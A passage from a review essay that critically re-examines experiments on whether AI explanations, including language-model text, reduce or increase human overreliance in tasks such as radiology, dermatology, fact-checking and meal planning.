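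The fifth experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Seventy-six people repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted paths on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted paths than for written directions. The exact amounts are doubtful because the published rule for adjusting the reward does not work as described. If someone always chooses the explanation, the reward should keep falling, but the rule would move it from 50 credits to 25 and then back up to 37.5.

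The results fit the model well overall, and it may also explain some of Bansal and colleagues' results. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were so easy to judge that explanations saved little effort, while the arguments about the law questions were too hard to check.

### How far a maze resembles a diagnosis

A highlighted path lets people verify the answer, but most medical explanations do not. A heatmap or a list of feature scores leaves out the remaining steps from the evidence to the diagnosis. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are incomplete and that the study's results may not apply to them.

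Some medical mistakes are visible in what the system shows, like a maze path that goes through a wall. Putting the date of an old platelet count in bold red would make such a mistake easier to spot, as turning the path blue does in the maze. But no formatting would reveal a planned transfusion that the system has no record of.

A developer would also need a way to locate the errors to highlight. Vasconcelos and colleagues could turn the path blue because they knew the layout of the maze and could detect an illegal move automatically. A program can similarly flag an old blood test, but if it could detect every wrong diagnosis, a doctor would not need to check the AI.

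Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues registered two similar experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages with the relevant words highlighted. They stopped these early because the effects did not appear large, and did not report the results. They think the task was too easy, since many people said they had skimmed or searched the text for key words. This is plausible and fits the model, but the clearest success for explanations still comes from a task the researchers adopted after a more realistic one had not worked.

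The incentives for checking are also different in a hospital. A wrong diagnosis matters far more than a 50-cent bonus, which should encourage checking. But doctors have less time, and they are not the ones who benefit most from the extra effort. Some participants enjoyed solving mazes, but clinicians may not enjoy checking dozens of prescriptions a day.

The maze experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance when the problem is hard to solve alone, the explanation is easy to check and it reveals the mistake. They don't show that explanations usually reduce overreliance. A box around a suspected rib fracture may come close to meeting these conditions, but a written argument for pneumonia often won't. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, X-ray readers accepted wrong advice even after taking the time to read such arguments.

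### Trust and responsibility

An explanation could both help people find an AI's mistakes and make them trust the AI too much. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to measure these opposing effects separately. Two hundred people judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave their own answer and could change it after seeing an AI's. About half also saw SHAP scores for the car's features. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

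Afterwards, people rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues used these ratings to model harmful switches, in which a person abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. People who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches than others who trusted it equally and held it equally responsible. But people who found it transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both of these went with more harmful switches. In standardised units, the total is

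$$-0.255+(0.796\times 0.265)+(0.664\times 0.327)\approx 0.17$$

The first term is the direct effect of transparency, the second is its effect through trust, and the third is its effect through responsibility. The second and third effects are harmful, and together they outweigh the direct benefit.

This total is the estimated effect of finding the AI transparent, not of seeing an explanation. The explanations increased perceived transparency only modestly (0.192), so their estimated effect on harmful switches through perceived transparency is about 0.192 × 0.17, or 0.03 standard deviations. The reported correlation of 0.105 between seeing explanations and making harmful switches implies that people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches each than people who did not, when the average was one. A difference this large could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.14).

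Cause and effect are also uncertain. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but not the levels of trust or responsibility. Participants who had just changed several answers to match the AI might then have described it as competent and responsible, partly to justify those changes. The apparent benefit of transparency is especially fragile. Perceived transparency was associated with a slightly higher number of harmful switches on its own, and with fewer only after the model adjusted for trust and responsibility, which were closely related to it. A stronger test would change one of these factors directly, for example by telling half of the participants that they would have to justify their decisions.

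Matschak and colleagues emphasise that trust and responsibility predicted harmful switches but did not significantly predict helpful ones, in which people changed a wrong answer to the AI's right one. However, perceived transparency had almost the same total effect on both kinds of switch (0.173 and 0.174). People who found the AI transparent seem to have followed it more often without becoming better at telling when it was right.

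### Highlighted gender words

People may also reject advice because something in the explanation looks wrong, even if it has little bearing on whether the advice is right. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga summarises an experiment by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl in which an AI read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants read biographies and decided whether to override the AI. The explanations highlighted either words relevant to the job, such as "research" and "schools", or gendered words, such as "he" and "she".

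Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gendered words, because they suspected bias. However, these overrides were no more accurate than the ones they made when it highlighted words about the job.

Their suspicion was reasonable, since gender is a bad reason to conclude that someone is a teacher. But the person may still be a teacher, and the highlighted word "she" doesn't help participants find out. To correct the AI's mistakes, participants had to judge the rest of the biography themselves, as they would have without an explanation.

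The opposite mistake may be harder to notice. A model can infer gender from other details, such as the subject someone teaches, and an explanation that highlights only those details will look relevant to the job. A developer could therefore reduce overrides by keeping gendered words out of the explanations, without making the predictions any less biased.

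## Experiments with written explanations from language models

The X-ray readers who accepted more wrong advice when it came with text were using a specialised model trained on radiology reports. General-purpose language models now write similar text about almost anything. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, observe that by default these models rarely give an answer without reasons.

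### How written explanations differ from other kinds

A written explanation is usually local, like a chart of feature scores, because it explains a single answer. But feature scores come from calculations on the model itself, whereas a language model writes its reasons much as it writes any other text, so it can produce a fluent argument for almost any answer.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT argue both for and against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT wrote that Neptune has 14 known moons and that this contradicted the claim.

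In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Sun proposes two methods for writing more faithful text. Faithfulness is also difficult to measure, and part of the thesis examines whether existing measures for step-by-step reasoning are reliable.

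Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answer, whereas adding SHAP scores to a prediction does not change the prediction. This is a problem for experimenters because people who receive a language model's explanations may also receive better or worse advice than the comparison group.

### Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning

This problem affects the most favourable result for written explanations, from a 2026 experiment with 101 US radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave each radiologist 20 cases from a New England Journal of Medicine quiz, for 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

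One group worked alone. The others saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Compared with no AI, plain diagnoses raised accuracy by 5.0 points and lists raised it by 2.5 points, but neither gain was statistically significant.

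Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the AI's mistakes. The rates at which radiologists overrode wrong advice don't support this. In the table, "advice" for the list format means the first diagnosis on the list.

| | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate: wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 69.4% | 20.0% | 69.6% |
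| Override rate: wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 75.0% | 36.7% | No such cases |
| Acceptance rate: right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Acceptance rate: right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |

Radiologists were no better at rejecting wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with a plain diagnosis. They accepted 30% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 28% with plain ones, which fits counts of 28 out of 92 and 34 out of 120. The reasoning seems to have helped more when the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong. Radiologists then accepted 94% of the diagnoses, compared with 81% in the plain format. This improved their accuracy but hardly suggests that they were checking the reasons.

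Part of the gain may also have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. If radiologists accept about 90% of right diagnoses and never find the right answer after seeing a wrong one, this 5-point difference would add 4.5 percentage points to their accuracy. The true contribution is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have found the right answer anyway.

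Spitzer and colleagues first tried to remove this advantage with a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain diagnosis. They then restricted the analysis to cases where the AI was equally correct or incorrect in every format. Accuracy on these cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with lists, 89.6% with plain diagnoses and 77.6% without AI, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

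These percentages are consistent with a comparison of only eight cases. The AI was probably right on all eight, since the radiologists would otherwise have struggled to score about 95%. The matched comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about how well radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

The published example of the plain format also includes some reasons, and the format averaged 63 words, against 189 for step-by-step reasoning. The experiment is therefore closer to a comparison of short and long explanations than to a comparison of explanations with no explanation.

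In the same example, a 59-year-old woman has a tumour in one eye and signs of cancer elsewhere. The step-by-step text gives the correct diagnosis, a melanoma that began in the eye. One step is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description includes no laboratory result, only the fact that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue. Fluent text like this can lead readers to assume that missing evidence exists.

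Lists worked badly when GPT-4's advice was wrong, even though they gave radiologists several alternatives. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of these the right one was second on the list. Radiologists still chose the wrong first diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options may make a list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

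That would not explain why they preferred the first option to the second. A simpler reason may be that the list was ranked and its comments argued for the first diagnosis and against the rest. In the published example, the first is labelled "Best Fit" and the last "Least Likely". Such a list is still one-sided advice, unlike a display that gives the best case for each answer. The wrong answers in the seven cases may also have been more tempting than those in the four cases that GPT-4 got wrong with step-by-step reasoning, so differences between the cases could partly explain the gap between formats.

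### Screening entries to a competition

Explanations brought no such improvement when people judged real competition entries. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries to a global health challenge run by MIT Solve. One group worked without AI, another saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third also saw a written rationale. According to an earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), the model was GPT-4 and the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners.

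Across 3,002 decisions, explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions. Evaluators followed the AI more when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that evaluators used the coherence of the text as a shortcut for judging the recommendation.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether advice with explanations was better than no advice. The 2025 paper says that both AI groups outperformed people working alone. A later paper, quoted at length in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), says that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Both accounts agree that adding explanations to the recommendations did not help.

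The later paper also reports that explanations made people especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an entry, including wrong ones. A recommendation counted as wrong if a panel of four experts disagreed with it, since nobody yet knew which projects would succeed. As a result of following these recommendations, people rejected substantially more entries that the panel would have advanced.

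In *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post about the later paper, the company Okoone reports that people's decisions matched the AI's recommendation about 54% of the time when they could not see it and roughly 75% of the time when they could, with or without an explanation.

If these rates are right, explanations can't have increased agreement much overall. They increased agreement with rejections, so agreement with recommendations to pass an entry probably stayed the same or fell. The errors fit this account, because people with explanations wrongly rejected more entries and wrongly advanced fewer. Reading a fluent list of an entry's faults may have made evaluators stricter rather than more deferential to the AI.

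### Does more persuasive text increase reliance?

If written explanations work by persuading people, more persuasive wording should make people follow the AI more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 online participants, who predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them predictions that were right about 70% of the time.

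Participants saw a prediction alone or with an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

Neutral explanations significantly increased how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), so developers can't prevent extra reliance just by keeping the tone neutral. The increase from mildly persuasive explanations was close to significant. Extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

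None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why following a mostly correct AI more often did not help. But the lack of a significant change in accuracy is weak evidence for this. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, if people accepted both its right and its wrong advice 5 percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by only 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

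Adding text to another explanation can have a similar effect. Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, asked people to identify dog breeds with an AI that showed heatmaps. Adding text from GPT-4o made people more confident and more likely to accept wrong identifications, but no more accurate overall.

### Laypeople and doctors judging skin conditions

Expertise might protect people from persuasive text, since experts can compare the reasons with what they already know. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined this in two experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In the first, 623 people with no medical background judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heatmap, similar images with the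 same label, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images.

The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy changed from their unaided level.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

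Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if they differed mainly in how persuasive they were. When the AI was wrong, text did more harm than a prediction alone, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain in accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for a prediction alone. Relative to the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong, so they would raise average accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. But average accuracy counts all errors equally, and dismissing a melanoma is far worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

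GPT-4V rarely described features that were not in the photographs. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the written explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. A layperson can see that the mole is asymmetrical and feel that she has checked the diagnosis. But harmless moles can also be asymmetrical, so she still does not know whether the diagnosis is right.

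People also had trouble judging the quality of the text. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated its explanation as poor, people were about 12 points more accurate with written explanations than with heatmaps. The gain suggests that even poor text was persuasive.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed a wider range of skin conditions and typed in their answers. Wrong AI advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while other people may use the explanation to form their initial opinion.

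This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it because the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. A doctor who abandoned her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong one would have been misled without becoming less accurate. How often the doctors accepted wrong advice would be a better measure.

Xu and colleagues gave the same task to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", which they defined as answering correctly only when the AI was right. This definition mixes deference with lack of knowledge, because a student who ignored the AI but could not diagnose the cases it got wrong would also count as deferential. Less experienced people would probably score higher on this measure even if they relied on the AI no more than doctors did.

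The doctors' accuracy rose 25.8 points with a prediction alone and 17.7 points with a prediction and a written explanation, although this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The doctors may also have been swayed by the AI's advice. In the written-explanation group, the share of deferential doctors was 19 points higher when they saw the advice before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first.

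### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Evidence from outside the model might help readers who lack expertise. Si and colleagues compared such evidence with written explanations by asking 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, using facts from Wikipedia. Some workers saw only the claim, some also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and some also saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation.

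| | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate overall as people who read the passages, and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than people with no help. They accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts and spent about as long on them as on the right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

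People's acceptance of wrong verdicts can't be attributed entirely to the explanations, because nobody saw ChatGPT's verdict without one. They might have accepted many of those verdicts anyway. With 16 people per group, the figure for wrong explanations is also based on only about 70 judgments.

Si and colleagues then showed another group ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. This reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate than those who read only the passages. Overreliance may have fallen partly because the two-sided display left out ChatGPT's verdict, so people had none to follow. A fifth group saw the passages together with the verdict and explanation. They relied less on wrong explanations than people who saw the explanation alone, but they were also no more accurate than the group with only the passages.

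Kim and colleagues isolated the effect of explanations more cleanly. They asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. The answers varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and included links to sources. Each person saw a mixture of these.

Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. This is better for trust calibration because people became more selective instead of more trusting in general.

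Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is a second way that explanations of wrong answers do harm, because someone satisfied with the first reply gives up the chance to catch the mistake later in the conversation.

People relied less on wrong explanations that contradicted themselves than on consistent explanations or on answers with no explanation. A contradiction is an unusually easy sign of error to spot, because a reader who knows nothing about Neptune can still see that 14 is more than 13. However, only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, and Kim and colleagues did not insert them at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

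Readers also can't rely on contradictions to alert them to wrong answers. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, and an error is harder to notice without a contradiction. Sources can help even when the model makes no visible mistake, but only if they are relevant and people open them.

### Why the results disagree

The choice of comparison group explains some of the disagreement. In the fact-checking experiment, people with explanations scored 15 points higher than unaided people but lower than ChatGPT alone, which judged 78% of the claims correctly. The radiologists' gain of 12.2 points was also measured against working without AI, so it includes the benefit of the advice itself. The experiments by Kim, Marusich, Xu and their colleagues kept the advice the same and changed only the explanation. Written explanations tended to increase non-experts' reliance on wrong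 advice in these experiments, though the evidence from Marusich and colleagues is only exploratory.

Expertise probably explains some of the remaining difference. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and could form their own diagnosis from the scans, whereas the fact-checkers did only slightly better than chance without help. But expertise can't explain all of it, because radiologists who saw lists followed most of the wrong first suggestions.

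How easily a reader can check an explanation may matter as much as how fluent it is. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows a mass in the liver can look for it. A competition judge who reads that a project lacks a convincing plan for growth has no quick way to check, and may find it easier to accept the argument than to argue against it. The cost-benefit model predicts more overreliance in the judge's case, regardless of how fluent the explanations are.

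These experiments can't separate the effects of expertise and ease of checking, because the participants with the most expertise often also had the most evidence to check. A better test would give experts and novices the same answers and explanations, and randomly choose who also gets the evidence needed to verify them. If novices with the evidence rejected wrong answers about as often as experts, designers could reduce automation bias more by supplying sources than by rewriting explanations.

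## How people use explanations, and interfaces that make them think first

Someone's final decision does not show whether they misread the explanation or never looked at it. A clearer explanation could help people who misread the old one but not people who skip explanations. Some researchers have therefore watched people use explanations, while others have built interfaces that make people think before they accept advice.

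### Skipping and misapplying explanations

In *Explainable recommendations and calibrated trust*, Naiseh, Cemiloglu and colleagues (2020) asked 12 pharmacists and 4 doctors from three UK hospitals to think aloud while screening prescriptions. Each clinician judged ten cases with a mock-up tool that showed a local, global, counterfactual or example-based explanation, or a confidence score. Each of these five types appeared once with a correct recommendation and once with a wrong one. To avoid drawing attention to the explanations, the researchers initially told the clinicians only that the study was about how medical staff use AI tools.

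The clinicians applied the explanation to their decision in 46% of the 160 cases. In the rest, they skipped it or misapplied it. Naiseh and colleagues found five reasons for skipping explanations and five for misapplying them.

| What went wrong | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped | Lack of curiosity | One clinician did not expect to learn anything new |
| Skipped | Obstacle to finishing the task | One doubted that busy staff could check every decision against an explanation |
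| Skipped | Redundant information | One said that pharmacists already know many of the rules shown |
| Skipped | Complexity | One would not bother to work out a global explanation but did read a counterfactual |
| Skipped | Lack of context | One called a counterfactual about the patient's age irrational, because nobody can change a patient's age |
| Misapplied | Misinterpretation | One thought that 44% certainty in a diagnosis was good |
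| Misapplied | Mistrust | One wanted to know which hospital's data lay behind an explanation |
| Misapplied | Search for confirmation | One looked only for past cases like those she or he had already seen |
| Misapplied | Overestimated understanding | One claimed to be able to predict the AI after two cases, but could not answer detailed questions about it |
| Misapplied | Habit | One assumed that an explanation was much like the previous one |

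Some of these behaviours are reasonable. A pharmacist who already knows a rule loses little by skipping an explanation that repeats it, and half of the recommendations were wrong, so some mistrust was sensible. Naiseh and colleagues conclude that users' errors were the main reason for poor trust calibration, but they don't report whether clinicians who skipped or misapplied explanations accepted more wrong advice than those who applied them.

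The 46% is also a poor guide to what happens in hospitals. People who have to talk through their decisions in front of a researcher may read more than they normally would. But clinicians also said they would normally discuss a difficult case with colleagues or see the patient, and they could do neither in the study.

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent people from misreading explanations. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they used two tools for inspecting models, including SHAP. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much and misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Their task was to find problems in a model rather than decide whether to follow its advice, but a clinician without technical training is unlikely to read the same charts better.

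### How long people look

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured how long people spent on explanations. In an online study, 283 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. They answered, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. The AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. One group saw no explanations, while the others saw how much each feature mattered, shown either as highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or text.

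Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45% of cases. In the bar-chart and text groups, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that the AI had not suggested, and 87% of those who saw it did not follow it. But this was the easiest case, and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on.

More generally, people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them. This is an efficient use of attention, but if the person and the AI have made the same mistake, the person probably won't read even an explanation that would reveal it.

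People were right 75% of the time when they took less than two seconds over the final answer and 67% of the time when they took more than 20 seconds, probably because they spent longer on harder cases. Quick decisions were therefore not necessarily careless.

When the AI contradicted their first answer, people switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text and bar charts held their attention longest and made them more likely to switch. Text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5, which would raise a switching rate of 36% to 79%. That makes people about twice as likely to switch, not 6.5 times as likely, as Spillner and colleagues write.

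The extra time did not clearly help people tell right advice from wrong. People with no AI experience who saw text switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% of the time when it was wrong. People with AI experience did better with text (51% and 37%) but not with bar charts (53% and 59%).

The comparison between formats has a serious weakness, because the data come from two rounds of the study. In the round with highlights or no explanation, the researchers chose the AI's predictions in advance and worked backwards from them to produce the feature scores. In the round with text and bar charts, they used a real model and SHAP. Some of the difference in switching may therefore come from the predictions or the scores rather than the format.

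Observations like these show that people often skip or misread explanations. To find out whether this causes overreliance, an experimenter has to get people to engage more with the explanations and see whether they accept wrong advice less often.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Buçinca and colleagues ran such an experiment with 199 online workers in 2021. Participants looked at photographs of meals. From lists of about ten options, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, showing the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another one.

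Two ordinary designs showed this information immediately, one of them with a warning when the AI was unsure. Three others used cognitive forcing, which required people to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. Another condition had no AI.

| | No AI | Shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
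| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong ingredient accepted from the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| Whole decision right, all cases | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole decision right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Whole wrong suggestion accepted | – | 30% | 26% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced overreliance when people chose which ingredient to remove (p = 0.003). Overreliance fell less for the whole decision, and that drop could easily be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing still removed the right ingredient much less often than people without AI did on the same meals.

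Forcing did not make people more accurate overall, because they also made less use of correct advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* points out. The published averages allow a rough estimate of the loss. If $A$ is accuracy over all cases and $A_w$ is accuracy when the AI is wrong, then accuracy when it is right is

$$A_r=\frac{A-0.25\,A_w}{0.75}$$

This gives 72% with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing for the ingredient to remove, and about 46% and 41% for the whole decision. The 5-point loss on three quarters of the cases cancelled most or all of the gain on the rest.

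It is also unclear whether forcing made people read the explanations. Someone could catch the AI's mistake by noticing that an ingredient was missing from its list, or just by looking at the photograph. To tell which people did, the researchers would have needed a forcing condition with suggestions but no explanations.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). On average, they also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but neither difference was significant. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. They base this partly on the finding that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

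They also report that forcing mainly benefited people high in need for cognition, but the evidence that this group benefited more is weak. Acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% in this group and from 50% to 37% among people low in need for cognition. Only the first fall was significant, but the two falls differ by just 7 points, and a rough calculation from the standard errors puts the margin of error on that difference at more than 20 points. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who removed the right ingredient by 21 points in one group and 17 in the other.

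The drop in trust and willingness to use the system was significant only among people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. This is a little surprising, since one might expect them to mind less. It suggests that designers need not avoid cognitive forcing because less motivated users would object to it.

Even so, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites the result as a reason to consider need for cognition when adapting AI support to individuals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strictest designs only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. To do that, a developer would need a good way to predict when the AI is likely to be wrong.

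Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also backfire with experts. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies in which radiologists who decided first used the advice less, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

Spillner and colleagues' data suggest one reason why deciding first could cause underreliance. The longer people had spent on their own answer, the less likely they were to give it up for the AI's. They may have become attached to their answer or had better reasons for it. But everyone in that analysis decided first, so it can't show how being required to do so changed their behaviour.

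### Partial explanations and advice on request

A gentler way to make people think is to leave part of the explanation for them to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network with links of different lengths, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions.

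In both tasks, people can complete the explanation themselves by adding up the lengths of the links or rereading the sentence. A clinician given half the reasons for a diagnosis may be unable to supply the rest, so the method will probably work best where answers are already easy to check, like the routes in the maze experiments.

Showing explanations only on request could save time for people who don't need them. The nearest evidence comes from Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, in which one group clicked a button to see the AI's suggestion. Their results did not differ significantly from those of people who decided first or had to wait. But the button revealed the suggestion and the explanation together, so the experiment tested advice on request more than explanations on request.

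If the system shows its recommendation and hides only the reasons, people might accept the recommendation without asking for the reasons. The clinicians who thought aloud often skipped explanations that were already on the screen, so they probably would have requested few. People are also least likely to ask when the AI agrees with them, which is when a shared mistake goes unnoticed.

### Explanations aimed at the user's likely mistake

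People may engage more with an explanation that addresses what they were already thinking. A contrastive explanation shows why the AI chose one option instead of another. It differs from a counterfactual, which describes how the case would have to change for the AI to choose differently, although the two are hard to tell apart when there are only two options.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built a system that predicts the user's likely mistake and explains why the AI disagrees with it. They had 628 people choose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system's explanation is that many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggests pilates because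 resistance training does less for flexibility.

The researchers trained one model on the choices of people who had no help, so that it could predict mistakes. A second model, trained on an expert's choices, supplied the correct recommendations and identified how the recommended exercise differed from the predicted one. GPT-4 then turned the differences into text. Other groups saw an ordinary one-sided explanation, a contrast with a randomly chosen exercise or a contrast with the answer they had just given, and one group had no AI help.

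Each participant chose exercises for 14 characters, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Participants also completed five cases alone before this and five afterwards, so the researchers could measure learning.

| | No AI | One-sided | Contrast with likely mistake | Contrast with random exercise | Decide first, then contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers alone, afterwards | 32% | 39% | 47% | 41% | 43% |
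| Wrong advice accepted | – | 58% | 58% | 54% | 59% |

Explanations that contrasted the AI's answer with a likely mistake taught people significantly more than one-sided explanations did. But they did not reduce overreliance, and accuracy with the AI was about the same with both types (56% and 58%). People evidently engaged with the explanations enough to learn from them, which is strong evidence that lack of engagement is not the only cause of overreliance.

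However, the AI's mistakes in this experiment were unusually hard to catch. When the AI was wrong, it suggested the exercise that people were most likely to choose by mistake. The explanation then compared that exercise with the next most likely mistake, so a person who thought carefully about the contrast would only have learned why one wrong answer was better than another.

This also means that the 58% includes many mistakes that people would have made alone. People answered 29% of these cases correctly without AI and 14% with it, so the wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 15 points.

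Deciding first did not reduce overreliance here, unlike in the meal experiment. One likely reason is that an initial answer helps only if it is better than the AI's. On the meal questions the AI got wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, and forcing clearly helped with that choice. They got the whole decision right only 18% of the time, and forcing had a small and uncertain effect on whether people accepted the whole suggestion. The exercise task is more like the whole meal decision. If someone's first answer is resistance training and the AI wrongly recommends it too, deciding first will only make them more confident.

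People who had to decide first also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who immediately saw the contrast with a predicted mistake. Need for cognition made no significant difference to how much people learned from contrasts. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view) learned more from the contrast with a predicted mistake than those who scored low (52% against 42% correct afterwards).

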